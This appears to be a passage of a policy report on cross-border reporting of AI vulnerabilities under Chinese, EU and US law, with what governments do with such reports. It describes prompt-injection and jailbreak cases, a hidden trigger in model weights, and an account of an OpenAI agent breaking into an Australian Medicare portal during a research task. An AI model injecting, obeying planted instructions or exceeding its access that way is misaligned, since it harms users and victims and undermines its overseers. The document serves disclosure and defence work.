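| Day 9, 14:00 | 72 hours have passed since the discovery | The Irish team and ENISA (CRA notification); a data protection authority (GDPR, the EU's data protection law) | For the first two, the general nature of the attack and the countermeasures; for the third, the data and people affected |
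| Day 20 | Marlow releases the fix | Customers who need to install it (RMSV) | The risk and the remedy; the researcher can publish once Marlow consents |
| Day 22 | 14 days have passed since the temporary protection | The Irish team and ENISA, on a cautious reading (CRA final report) | The flaw's severity, the fix, and any attacker Marlow has identified |
| Day 34 | 14 days have passed since the fix | The Irish team and ENISA, on a lenient reading (CRA final report) | The same |
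| Day 36 | 30 days have passed since the discovery | American customers whose Social Security numbers the attacker took, in states with a 30-day limit | What the attacker took |

### When each deadline starts

The Chinese deadline is the hardest to determine. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, translates the trigger for the provider's duties as "discovering or being informed of" a vulnerability. On that wording, the researcher's message starts the two-day period, and Marlow has until 09:00 on day 2. Garrigues instead counts the two days from detection, which Marlow could take to mean the moment its engineers confirmed the flaw. That would give it another 30 hours, but it has little reason to rely on this reading because its engineers confirm the flaw 18 hours before the earlier deadline.

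It is also unclear which company's knowledge starts the two-day period. The RMSV apply to providers in mainland China, and the report went to the company in San Francisco. Marlow could argue that the two days begin only when the San Francisco company tells the Shanghai one. Marlow has a motive to wait, since the filing will describe a flaw that it can't yet fix. But MIIT could treat the two companies as one, and a deliberate delay would look like evasion.

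Marlow may start another Chinese deadline when it tells the model's developer about the attack. If that developer also provides products in China and the fault lies partly in its model, the developer has learned of a vulnerability in its own product.

In the EU, no deadline starts on day 0, because a good-faith test is not an attack. The customer's complaint on day 6 is a harder case. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a complaint can start the 24 hours like any other source of knowledge. Under the European Commission's March 2026 draft guidance, a company must assess such a complaint immediately, but the 24 hours start only once it is reasonably certain of an attack. One misdirected contract could be a user's mistake, so 14:00, when the logs show the thefts, is the better starting point. Marlow would struggle to defend that time if it had left the complaint unread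 all weekend.

Marlow's temporary protection on day 8 probably counts as a mitigation, so the final EU report would be due on day 22, only two days after the full fix. ENISA's platform shows no countdown for this report, so Marlow has to track the deadline on its own.

No federal deadline applies to Marlow in the United States. Even if it were a listed company, a theft from 30 customers would probably not be material enough to report to investors. Only state breach laws might apply, depending on what the files contained.

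### Warning customers before there is a fix

From day 6 Marlow must warn customers about an attack it can't fully stop, but it doesn't have to warn the public. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a company can limit the details to the customers concerned, particularly if publication would help attackers, and say more after it has dealt with the flaw.

Marlow could tell the 30 victims what the attacker took and advise everyone else to stop the agent from sending files automatically. Some recipients will forward the message to journalists or post it online, so it should contain nothing that would help an attacker.

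### China may learn of the flaw first

If Marlow files on day 2, MIIT will have a description of the flaw four days before any EU duty arises and 18 days before the fix. The police notification centre and CNCERT receive the report at the same time, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The Irish team may not hear about the flaw until day 7, and no US agency has to be told.

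Marlow can close most of this gap by voluntarily telling the Irish team and CISA on the day it files in China. Two more organisations would then know about an unfixed flaw, but several Chinese agencies would already know, and the Irish and American teams could watch for attacks. Telling them seems worth the risk for a flaw that exposes private files.

### What the Shanghai office can send abroad

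In this example the information travels into China, so the Chinese limit on overseas recipients shouldn't stop San Francisco from sending Dublin or ENISA what its own engineers know.

The difficulty begins if staff in Shanghai learn something new. Suppose that on day 10 a tester there writes a hidden instruction in Chinese that defeats the draft fix. The tester can probably send the discovery to San Francisco, since the limit exempts a product's provider. But if MIIT regards only the Shanghai subsidiary as the provider, the parent company is an overseas organisation that the exemption doesn't cover. Writing directly to the Irish team or the researcher in Boston would be riskier still, since neither provides the product.

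Marlow could avoid the problem by testing the fix entirely outside China, but might then miss attacks that a native Chinese speaker would think of. If Shanghai staff take part, they should send their results only to the parent company. Marlow should also get Chinese legal advice before the parent forwards any of those results to a foreign government.

The same limit would apply to an independent researcher in Shanghai, even after the attacks began.

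### When a bounty blocks a warning to a rival

Suppose the researcher sends the same email to her own account on a rival's agent, and it works there too. The terms of Marlow's bounty forbid her to discuss her finding without written consent. The wording of that ban determines whether it also covers her test of the rival's product.

By day 7, two Chinese agencies, a police notification centre, the Irish team and ENISA could all know about the attack on Marlow, while the rival knows nothing. No duty in the timeline requires Marlow to warn a competitor. The Irish team could warn the rival, but only if somebody told it that the rival's agent has the same flaw.

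In a 2026 case, the security company Wiz found that a malicious folder of code could make the approval prompts in six AI coding assistants misleading. A programmer who thought they were approving a harmless change could let the assistant write files elsewhere on the computer, which could allow an attacker to run code. *Policy Pulse* reported that by July Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed the flaw and two smaller companies were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, though it had added a relevant warning to its product nine days before Wiz's report arrived. If Wiz had first signed a strict agreement with one of the six companies, it might have been unable to warn the other five.

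The disagreement also affects deadlines. If two companies sell agents with the same flaw in China and only one considers it a vulnerability, MIIT may receive only one report. The RMSV don't define the term, so the other company could defend its decision.

The researcher should ask Marlow on day 0 for written permission to warn other affected developers. If Marlow refuses, she can ask it to contact the rival. The attacks on day 6 would give her a much stronger argument, but Marlow has no duty to tell her about them. Even if she finds out, the contract still binds her, although the embargo would effectively be over by CERT/CC's standards.

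### If nobody exploits the flaw

Without the attack on day 6, Marlow would not have to send the CRA's early warning, notification or final report, and it would have no stolen data to report under EU, Chinese or American law. Chinese law would still require Marlow to report the flaw to MIIT within two days, fix it, and tell customers how to install the update.

A failed attack is a borderline case. If the logs show that someone sent customers the malicious email but the agent ignored it every time, this is probably a near miss, which Marlow may report voluntarily under the CRA. Marlow should first make sure that every attempt failed, because the researcher's attack worked in 14 of the 20 attempts the engineers made.

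Even an unexploited flaw will have more consequences in the EU from December 2027, when the CRA will start to ban companies from placing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the market. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a researcher's confidential report can be enough to make a flaw known. If Marlow planned to launch a new agent with the same flaw on day 10, it would have to use its risk assessment to decide whether it could launch safely. The version already on sale is treated differently because, as Orrick explains, later downloads of the same version don't count as placing a new product on the market.

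### If the flaw is a universal jailbreak

Now suppose Marlow runs its own model as a chatbot that people use only through a browser. On day 0 the researcher reports a universal jailbreak, as in case A. On day 6 Marlow sees criminals using the jailbreak to write attack software, and on day 20 Marlow blocks it.

Marlow no longer has to file the CRA reports, because a browser-only chatbot is generally not a product under that law. It also no longer has to send the data breach notices, because nobody has taken users' data. Users have nothing to install, so Marlow doesn't have to explain an update to them.

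China's two-day deadline becomes uncertain, leaving only the duty to report illegal content, which has no fixed deadline. The misuse seen on day 6 is unlikely to be serious enough on its own to require a report under the EU's AI Act or the American state laws.

Marlow could therefore see criminals misusing its chatbot on day 6 and have no clear duty to tell any Western government. But the bounty's confidentiality terms would matter more than before, because the researcher might be the only person who knows that the same text works on other companies' chatbots.

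### The five cases by jurisdiction

This table shows whether the developer must tell a government. It assumes that the developer sells commercial products in all three places and that the trigger in case C makes a coding model write insecure programs. "May report" means reporting is voluntary. "Unclear" means the law is unsettled or the answer depends on further facts, such as what an attacker took.

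| Case | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: universal jailbreak, not yet misused | unclear | may report | may report |
| A: criminals use it, without causing a disaster | unclear | unclear | may report |
| B: prompt injection, not yet exploited | must report | may report | may report |
| B: an attacker steals customers' files | must report | must report | unclear |
| C: hidden trigger in weights, not yet used | must report | unclear | may report |
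| C: an attacker uses the trigger | must report | unclear | may report |
| D: bug in agent-connecting software, not yet exploited | must report | may report | may report |
| D: an attacker exploits the bug | must report | must report | may report |
| E: agent breaks into another company's system | unclear | unclear | may report |

### Common mistakes

- **Relying on the EU platform's countdown.** In October ENISA said that the platform set the 72-hour deadline at 48 hours after the early warning. If Marlow filed its warning at 18:00 on day 6, the platform would show the next report as due 20 hours too early. ENISA planned to correct this. It upgraded the platform on 4 November, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, so companies should check how the countdown works now.
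- **Filing once for each subsidiary.** The CRA requires one notification per exploited vulnerability or severe incident, however many EU offices the company has.
- **Assuming that a CRA report covers stolen personal data.** The data protection authority needs its own notice. Addleshaw Goddard points out that a proposed single EU entry point would combine the reporting channels but leave the different thresholds and deadlines in place.
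- **Ignoring old versions.** A company must report attacks on a product even after it has stopped supporting it.
- **Putting the attack in the title.** ENISA's glossary advises companies to leave unnecessary confidential details out of a report's title. The text of a prompt injection is a good example of what to omit.
- **Filing in the EU just to be safe.** Only the national team can close a mistaken notification. If nobody has exploited the flaw, the company should contact that team directly.
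- **Using the manufacturers' platform as a researcher.** The national team may mark the submission as invalid.
- **Giving up when the platform is down.** The company should contact the national team if the matter is urgent, and must still file once the platform is working again.

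## What governments do with reports and what crosses borders

A government that learns of an unfixed flaw can warn the people at risk, or it can use the flaw to break into other people's systems. Fear of such break-ins gives companies and researchers a reason to tell governments less, and governments a reason to tell each other less. Most of the concern is about China, because its law gives the state descriptions of unfixed flaws.

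### How reports could reach Chinese intelligence

In their 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso traced what happens after a company files a report with MIIT. They pieced the route together from regulations, membership lists, procurement documents and the help pages of government websites:

1. MIIT's platform, the NVDB, passes the report to the police and to CNCERT, the national response team, as described earlier.
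2. CNCERT runs its own database, the CNVD, which passes vulnerability data to partner organisations so that they can protect their customers.
3. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also include a military contractor with a reported link to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem, and a university centre that researches both attack and defence.

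The RMSV do not mention the Ministry of State Security. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared the arrangement to making American companies report flaws to CISA and then telling the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to partner with CISA on the database.

Cary and Del Rosso could not see which reports MIIT forwards, how soon, or in how much detail, because only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can use the NVDB. The partner lists show that an intelligence office is entitled to data from the CNVD, but not that it has received a report of a particular flaw before the fix. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with hacking missions would be negligent not to use such access, which is a plausible argument from motive but not evidence of use.

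A second, more direct route doesn't depend on the RMSV. The Ministry of State Security runs the CNNVD, a database whose private-sector partners agree to supply it with vulnerabilities. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso use these quotas and a list of 151 partners to calculate that the ministry receives at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year. This figure reflects what partners are required to submit, and nobody outside the system has counted what they actually submit. The two routes share members, since 48 of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso found on the NVDB's membership lists also contribute to the CNNVD.

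Other accounts are less careful about what is known. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to Congress, says outright that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the American security company Recorded Future, says the rules, together with contests and private contractors, "likely" sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

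### Publication delays in the CNNVD

The best evidence that the ministry has held flaws back predates the RMSV. In 2017 Recorded Future compared publication dates in the CNNVD with those in the US database. The CNNVD was generally faster, but it was slow to publish some of the most serious flaws. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry had probably passed these to its hackers first. The ministry then wiped the historical data from its website, according to Cary and Del Rosso. This suggests that the delays were not merely administrative.

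Newer figures look more reassuring at first. Edwards's *Red Vulns Rising* compared about 15 years of Chinese entries with the CVE catalogue. The CNNVD published 84% of the matching entries within a week of the CVE record, while CNCERT's database, which has a more ordinary defensive purpose, published only 27% that quickly.

The Chinese databases occasionally published first, by about three months on average. This happened with about 1,400 entries, or 0.55% of the matches in the CNNVD and 0.18% in the CNVD. The early entries tended to be less severe, which would fit a policy of withholding the most serious flaws. But Edwards also found many apparent manual-entry errors in the dates, so some of these entries may not have been early.

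We can learn little about secret flaws from these delays, because a flaw that the ministry keeps to itself never appears in the comparison. Cary and Del Rosso traced every vulnerability the CNNVD published to information that was already public. A database that copies public information can publish those flaws promptly while leaving out others that its operators keep secret. The NVDB, where the RMSV reports go, published no vulnerabilities at the time of Cary and Del Rosso's study.

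Cary and Del Rosso's most suggestive figure is the drop in published flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. CNCERT published a few hundred of these flaws in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022, the first full year of the RMSV. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if MIIT had been telling manufacturers about flaws, the manufacturers would have fixed them and CNCERT would have published the details. They suspect that manufacturers are not hearing from MIIT. Slow administration could also explain some of the fall.

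### Microsoft's findings

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers can use before the product's maker has a fix. Microsoft (2022) said in its annual Digital Defense Report that hackers based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year. It said the increase "likely reflects" the first full year of the disclosure rules (quoted in SecurityWeek).

The timing makes this a weak inference. Microsoft's data ran from July 2021 to June 2022, and the RMSV took effect in September 2021, so only ten months of the data fell under the new rules. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, also counted a record 81 exploited zero-days worldwide in 2021, compared with 55 in 2022. Some of the increase among Chinese groups may therefore have come from a worldwide rise or from better detection.

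Microsoft's examples don't support its case much either. According to Risky Biz News, a security newsletter, Microsoft listed five zero-days as possible cases of abuse. SolarWinds had patched one of them, in a file-transfer product, in July 2021, before the rules applied. Another, in Microsoft's own Exchange email software, had featured in a Chinese hacking contest that October, so the contest is at least as likely a source as a company's report to MIIT. Risky Biz News noted that nobody had found solid evidence for the theory.

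Microsoft also misdescribed the RMSV, which let finders tell a product's owner about a vulnerability before the government reviews it. The Record's *Microsoft accuses China of abusing vulnerability disclosure requirements* includes a passage in which Microsoft said the government must review a vulnerability before the owner hears about it.

China's Foreign Ministry did not respond when The Record asked about Microsoft's claims. The government generally says it opposes hacking and is itself a major victim. The RMSV's stated purpose is to prevent security risks, and the regulations forbid anyone from using vulnerabilities to endanger networks. Cary and Del Rosso accept that the system probably helps Chinese defenders too, since security companies that see a report early can start detecting attacks before there is a patch.

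| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must describe unfixed flaws to MIIT, which must inform CNCERT and the police | The RMSV | Documented |
| An intelligence office is a partner of CNCERT's database | Partner lists | Documented |
| That office receives RMSV reports before a fix exists | Its partnership | Inferred |
| The Ministry of State Security delayed publishing severe flaws | Recorded Future's 2017 comparison | Good statistical evidence, from before the RMSV |
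| The RMSV caused Chinese hackers to use more zero-days | Microsoft's observations | Inferred, on weak evidence |
| Hackers used a particular flaw that a company had reported to MIIT | None of these works identifies one | Not shown |

The inferences still matter to a company deciding what to file, because it can't check what happens to its report, and the intelligence service has a motive, a past record and a plausible way to get the report. It makes sense for the company to assume that a skilled attacker may read the report, and to fix the flaw as fast as possible.

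### American and European use of reported flaws

The US government acknowledges that it keeps some flaws secret. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter it published in 2017, an agency that discovers or obtains an unknown flaw must normally submit it to a board of officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for spying. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the vendor, usually within seven business days. Agreements with contractors or foreign partners can keep a flaw out of the process.

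A declassified report shows that the US government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but doesn't give the number it kept secret, so outsiders can't tell how often it chooses secrecy. The risk of keeping flaws secret is well documented. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years, someone stole and published its attack tool, and in 2017 North Korean hackers used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Public evidence of a government keeping a flaw and losing control of it is stronger for the US than for China.

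The main difference from China is that American agencies find or buy flaws, and no general law makes companies hand them over. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report that urged the United States to strengthen its own supply. Reports to civilian agencies have some protection, because CISA's template for federal agencies' disclosure policies includes a promise to use submitted information only for defence. A later administration could change that policy, but China's rules contain no equivalent promise for the reports that companies must file.

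The EU also compels companies to report flaws, but mostly ones that attackers already know about, which are less useful to a spy. The CRA doesn't include the ban on intelligence use that security experts asked for, and such a ban would be hard to write because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Spain's intelligence service runs one of the country's response teams. Neither this nor the partner list in Beijing proves that either country misuses reports. The evidence against China is stronger, because its law requires companies to report unfixed flaws and there are signs that its intelligence service has delayed publishing some.

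Jailbreaks don't fit the American process well. Its charter covers weaknesses in information systems, so an agency that found a universal jailbreak could argue that it had no duty even to consider telling the developer.

### What Chinese researchers report abroad

Software makers usually credit the people who report flaws to them, so researchers can use the credits to check whether reports from China have fallen. The Atlantic Council did this in 2022 and, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft thinks China could be stockpiling cybercrime threats*, found fewer reports from China and more anonymous ones.

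The two trends may be connected. A researcher in Shanghai who worries about the limits on sharing flaws abroad might still report one to an American company, which the RMSV allow, but ask not to be named. If so, the company has lost very little. The credits don't show whether a researcher has done this or stopped reporting.

American policy also reduced the reports. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary of the same research, reports from certain Chinese security companies fell significantly after the United States put those companies on a trade blacklist, and this happened before the RMSV. A more direct account comes from only one foreign manufacturer, which Cary and Del Rosso don't name. It told them that reports from China about its products had dropped sharply, and that although it was filing its own flaws with the NVDB, it was not receiving flaws that other people had found in its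 products.

Chinese teams dominated Pwn2Own, an international contest that pays for new attacks and passes the flaws to vendors, until 2017, when China stopped its researchers from travelling to such events. That year, the chief executive of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, said that vulnerabilities were strategic resources that should stay in China. China then set up its own contests, including the Tianfu Cup, where an attack on iPhones won a prize in November 2018. MIT Technology Review later reported that US officials had concluded that Chinese state hackers used the attack against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019.

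So the RMSV probably reduced reporting to foreign vendors, but they reinforced a change that had begun about four years earlier, and nobody has separated their effect from that of American sanctions. The total number of reports may also be a poor measure of the loss. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* argues that China relies on a fairly small group of elite civilian hackers to find critical weaknesses. If a few dozen of them stopped reporting abroad, the loss could be serious but barely change the total.

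AI developers rarely publicly credit the people who find jailbreaks, and their bounty agreements often prevent finders from discussing the jailbreaks. As a result, nobody can make the same comparison for AI flaws.

### Microsoft's limits on its Chinese partners

Since 2008 Microsoft has given selected security companies early details of flaws through its Active Protections Program (MAPP), so that they can protect customers as soon as a patch arrives. About a dozen of these companies are Chinese. In July 2025 attackers widely exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft traced attacks back to 7 July, the day before its first patch.

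Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that MAPP members heard about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, the security company whose contest had alerted Microsoft to the flaw, thought a leak from a member was the most likely explanation. The dates support that view, because the first attackers had no patch to study. But they could have found the flaw independently, and Microsoft has not publicly accused any member.

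In August 2025, Microsoft stopped sending its Chinese partners proof-of-concept code. Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reports that the limit applies to companies in any country that requires them to report vulnerabilities to the government. These companies now get a general written description instead. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that they receive it at the same time as the patch.

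This removes the head start the companies joined to get. The Chinese companies' customers, who include many ordinary users of Microsoft products, may wait longer for protection. *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (The Wire China, 2025) quotes Cary, who described Microsoft as trying to balance protecting users in China against the chance that attackers would get the information.

The limit is reasonable, though the reporting law is an imperfect test of risk. On the narrow reading of the RMSV, a Chinese security company doesn't have to tell MIIT about a flaw in a Microsoft product it doesn't supply. The bigger danger seems to be a partner that also reports flaws to the CNNVD, because it has a quota to fill.

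AI developers that set up early warnings across borders will face the same choice. A version of Microsoft's compromise would suit them. Companies in countries with mandatory reporting would learn what kind of jailbreak exists and how to detect it, but would not get the jailbreak's text until it no longer worked.

### What the British and American AI institutes publish

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release and publishes some of its findings, including how long its testers took to find universal jailbreaks. They spent six hours on GPT-5.5. In December 2025 the institute compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. Publishing these times shows other developers and governments that better safeguards are possible, without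 giving attackers a method to copy.

CAISI, the American testing centre, used to publish its findings too. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak technique, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Both DeepSeek and its users could act on that information.

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. That account is second-hand and relies on unnamed people. The halt in publishing is better established. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. It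 is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The rules for testing are also hard to obtain. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September. The White House later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

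Some secrecy is sensible, because a report explaining how a model found a new way into power stations would help attackers. But publishing a jailbreak count or a success rate rarely helps them, and withholding it leaves foreign governments and smaller developers dependent on what the companies say. The British and American institutes may still share results privately, as they did when they tested models together in 2024, but institutes outside that relationship would get less.

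### Channels between China and the West

China's counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and government research bodies that began work in early 2025. It represents China in talks with foreign institutes but isn't a regulator, and its members remain separate organisations. China was not one of the ten governments and blocs that formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU and Australia.

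A foreign institute would have particular reason to be cautious about sending this association a working jailbreak, because one of its members is CAICT, a research academy under MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso list CAICT among the four organisations that oversee MIIT's vulnerability platform. Information given to safety researchers could reach the reporting system through their colleagues, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

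Older channels include CNCERT's incident-response agreements with at least 31 national response teams, but neither the list of teams nor the terms are public, so it is unclear whether the agreements cover AI flaws. A developer can also write directly to another developer. China and Western governments do not appear to have announced a channel specifically for AI flaws, and finders in China are not free to create one because of the limits on sending unpublished vulnerabilities abroad.

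### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Friendly countries also fail to pass on urgent information. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released to parliament:

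| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have heard |

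The agent's task, researching medical spending, was legitimate, which makes this a real example of case E. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and retrieved non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of public products.

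OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 days. It found the breach while searching through billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in. As in that case, a reporting deadline would not have helped while OpenAI was unaware, but it could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI then took to write to the victim. If the five-day limit in the EU's Code of Practice had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 17 August.

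Even that report would have gone to Brussels. Under the AI incident laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU, reports go to the authorities named in each law, wherever the break-in happens. Australia would still not have been told unless those authorities or the developer chose to pass the news on.

The way OpenAI reported the breach caused more delay. It reported a "security vulnerability" to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The term was accurate, since the portal had a flaw that someone else could have used, but an AI agent had already used it. An incident of that kind needed a phone call to a senior official. Services Australia is also at fault. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and took five days to confirm the flaw, and Australia's AI Safety Institute waited nine days for the news.

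OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Australia would require AI companies to report breaches and would create a regulator that could impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that telling victims was currently voluntary, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

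The duty does not exist yet. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the government's review as advising it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The review set no rule or starting date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It is also considering an offence of failing to prevent such incidents. If it creates that offence, it should limit how prosecutors may use a company's own report, so that companies aren't afraid to report fully.

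### Whether to share a working jailbreak

People who favour sharing reports widely argue that it makes every model safer, because a developer that never hears about a jailbreak that works on several models can't block it, and that developer may have users in every country.

The opposing argument is that a working jailbreak or model weakness is too useful to give to a rival. It could let a foreign intelligence service hack with a stronger model than its own, or help a competitor copy the model's abilities. A government that sees vulnerabilities as strategic resources will presumably see jailbreaks and model weaknesses the same way.

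How useful a flaw is to a rival depends on how long it keeps working and what it gives access to. A jailbreak for a hosted chatbot is a fairly poor weapon because anyone who uses it has to send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can notice them, and a single update may disable it. An attacker who uses an ordinary zero-day leaves no such trace with the software's maker. Sharing the jailbreak text with the other affected developers is therefore a modest risk, and the risk falls further once the first developer has blocked the jailbreak.

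The case for secrecy is much stronger for prompt injections. Suppose officials in one country use an email agent, and a finder discovers how to make it send out their files. That discovery would be as useful to another country's spies as any software zero-day. Until there is a fix, only the companies that can provide one should have the details, whatever country those companies are in. A hidden trigger in downloadable weights would stay useful to spies for even longer.

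Governments that spy on each other still share an interest in keeping terrorists from using jailbreaks to get help with biological weapons. Washington therefore gains nothing from leaving a Chinese chatbot vulnerable to these jailbreaks, nor does Beijing from leaving an American one vulnerable. The argument for warning a developer in a rival country is strongest for this kind of flaw, but a leak would also do the most harm. The warning should go straight to the developer and leave out the model's dangerous answers.

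Cary and Del Rosso raise a separate objection to making companies give CISA whatever they give MIIT. CISA doesn't defend private networks, and vendors took only about nine days on average to patch a flaw in 2018–2019. That is a good argument against a general mandate for ordinary software. It is less persuasive for an AI flaw that takes months to repair, because a government that knew about the flaw could at least switch off the affected agent in its own offices in the meantime.

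### What could cross borders at low risk

| Information | Risk of sharing it abroad | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| News that an agent has broken into a foreign system | Low | Tell the victim and its government at once |
| Numbers of jailbreaks, their severity, and how long testers took to find them | Low | Publish |
| Test methods that use harmless requests | Low | Publish |
| Fingerprints of weight files that contain a hidden trigger | Low | Publish, with a link to clean files |
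| A general description of an attack and how to detect it | Low to moderate | Share with institutes and developers |
| The text of a jailbreak that developers have blocked | Moderate, since variants may work | Share with developers whose models may be affected |
| A working prompt injection or trigger phrase | High | Send only to those who can fix it |
| Weapons instructions that a model produced | Very high | Don't send |

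A file's fingerprint is a short code calculated from its contents. Someone who has downloaded a model can use the fingerprint to check whether their copy is affected without learning the trigger phrase.

Governments would find it easiest to start with victim notices. Each AI institute could name a contact who answers at any hour and knows whom to call in that country's government. China could take part without sending anyone details of an unfixed flaw, because a notice needs to include only whose agent entered which system, when, and what it took. The victim's staff can then look for the flaw themselves.

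Exchanges of test results would take longer to arrange. A Chinese laboratory can probably publish a success rate without breaking the RMSV, but it would want MIIT's assurance that the rate doesn't count as unpublished vulnerability information. American companies would want a similar assurance about export controls, after the Commerce Department used them against Claude Fable 5. Until they have one, their lawyers may block even low-risk exchanges.
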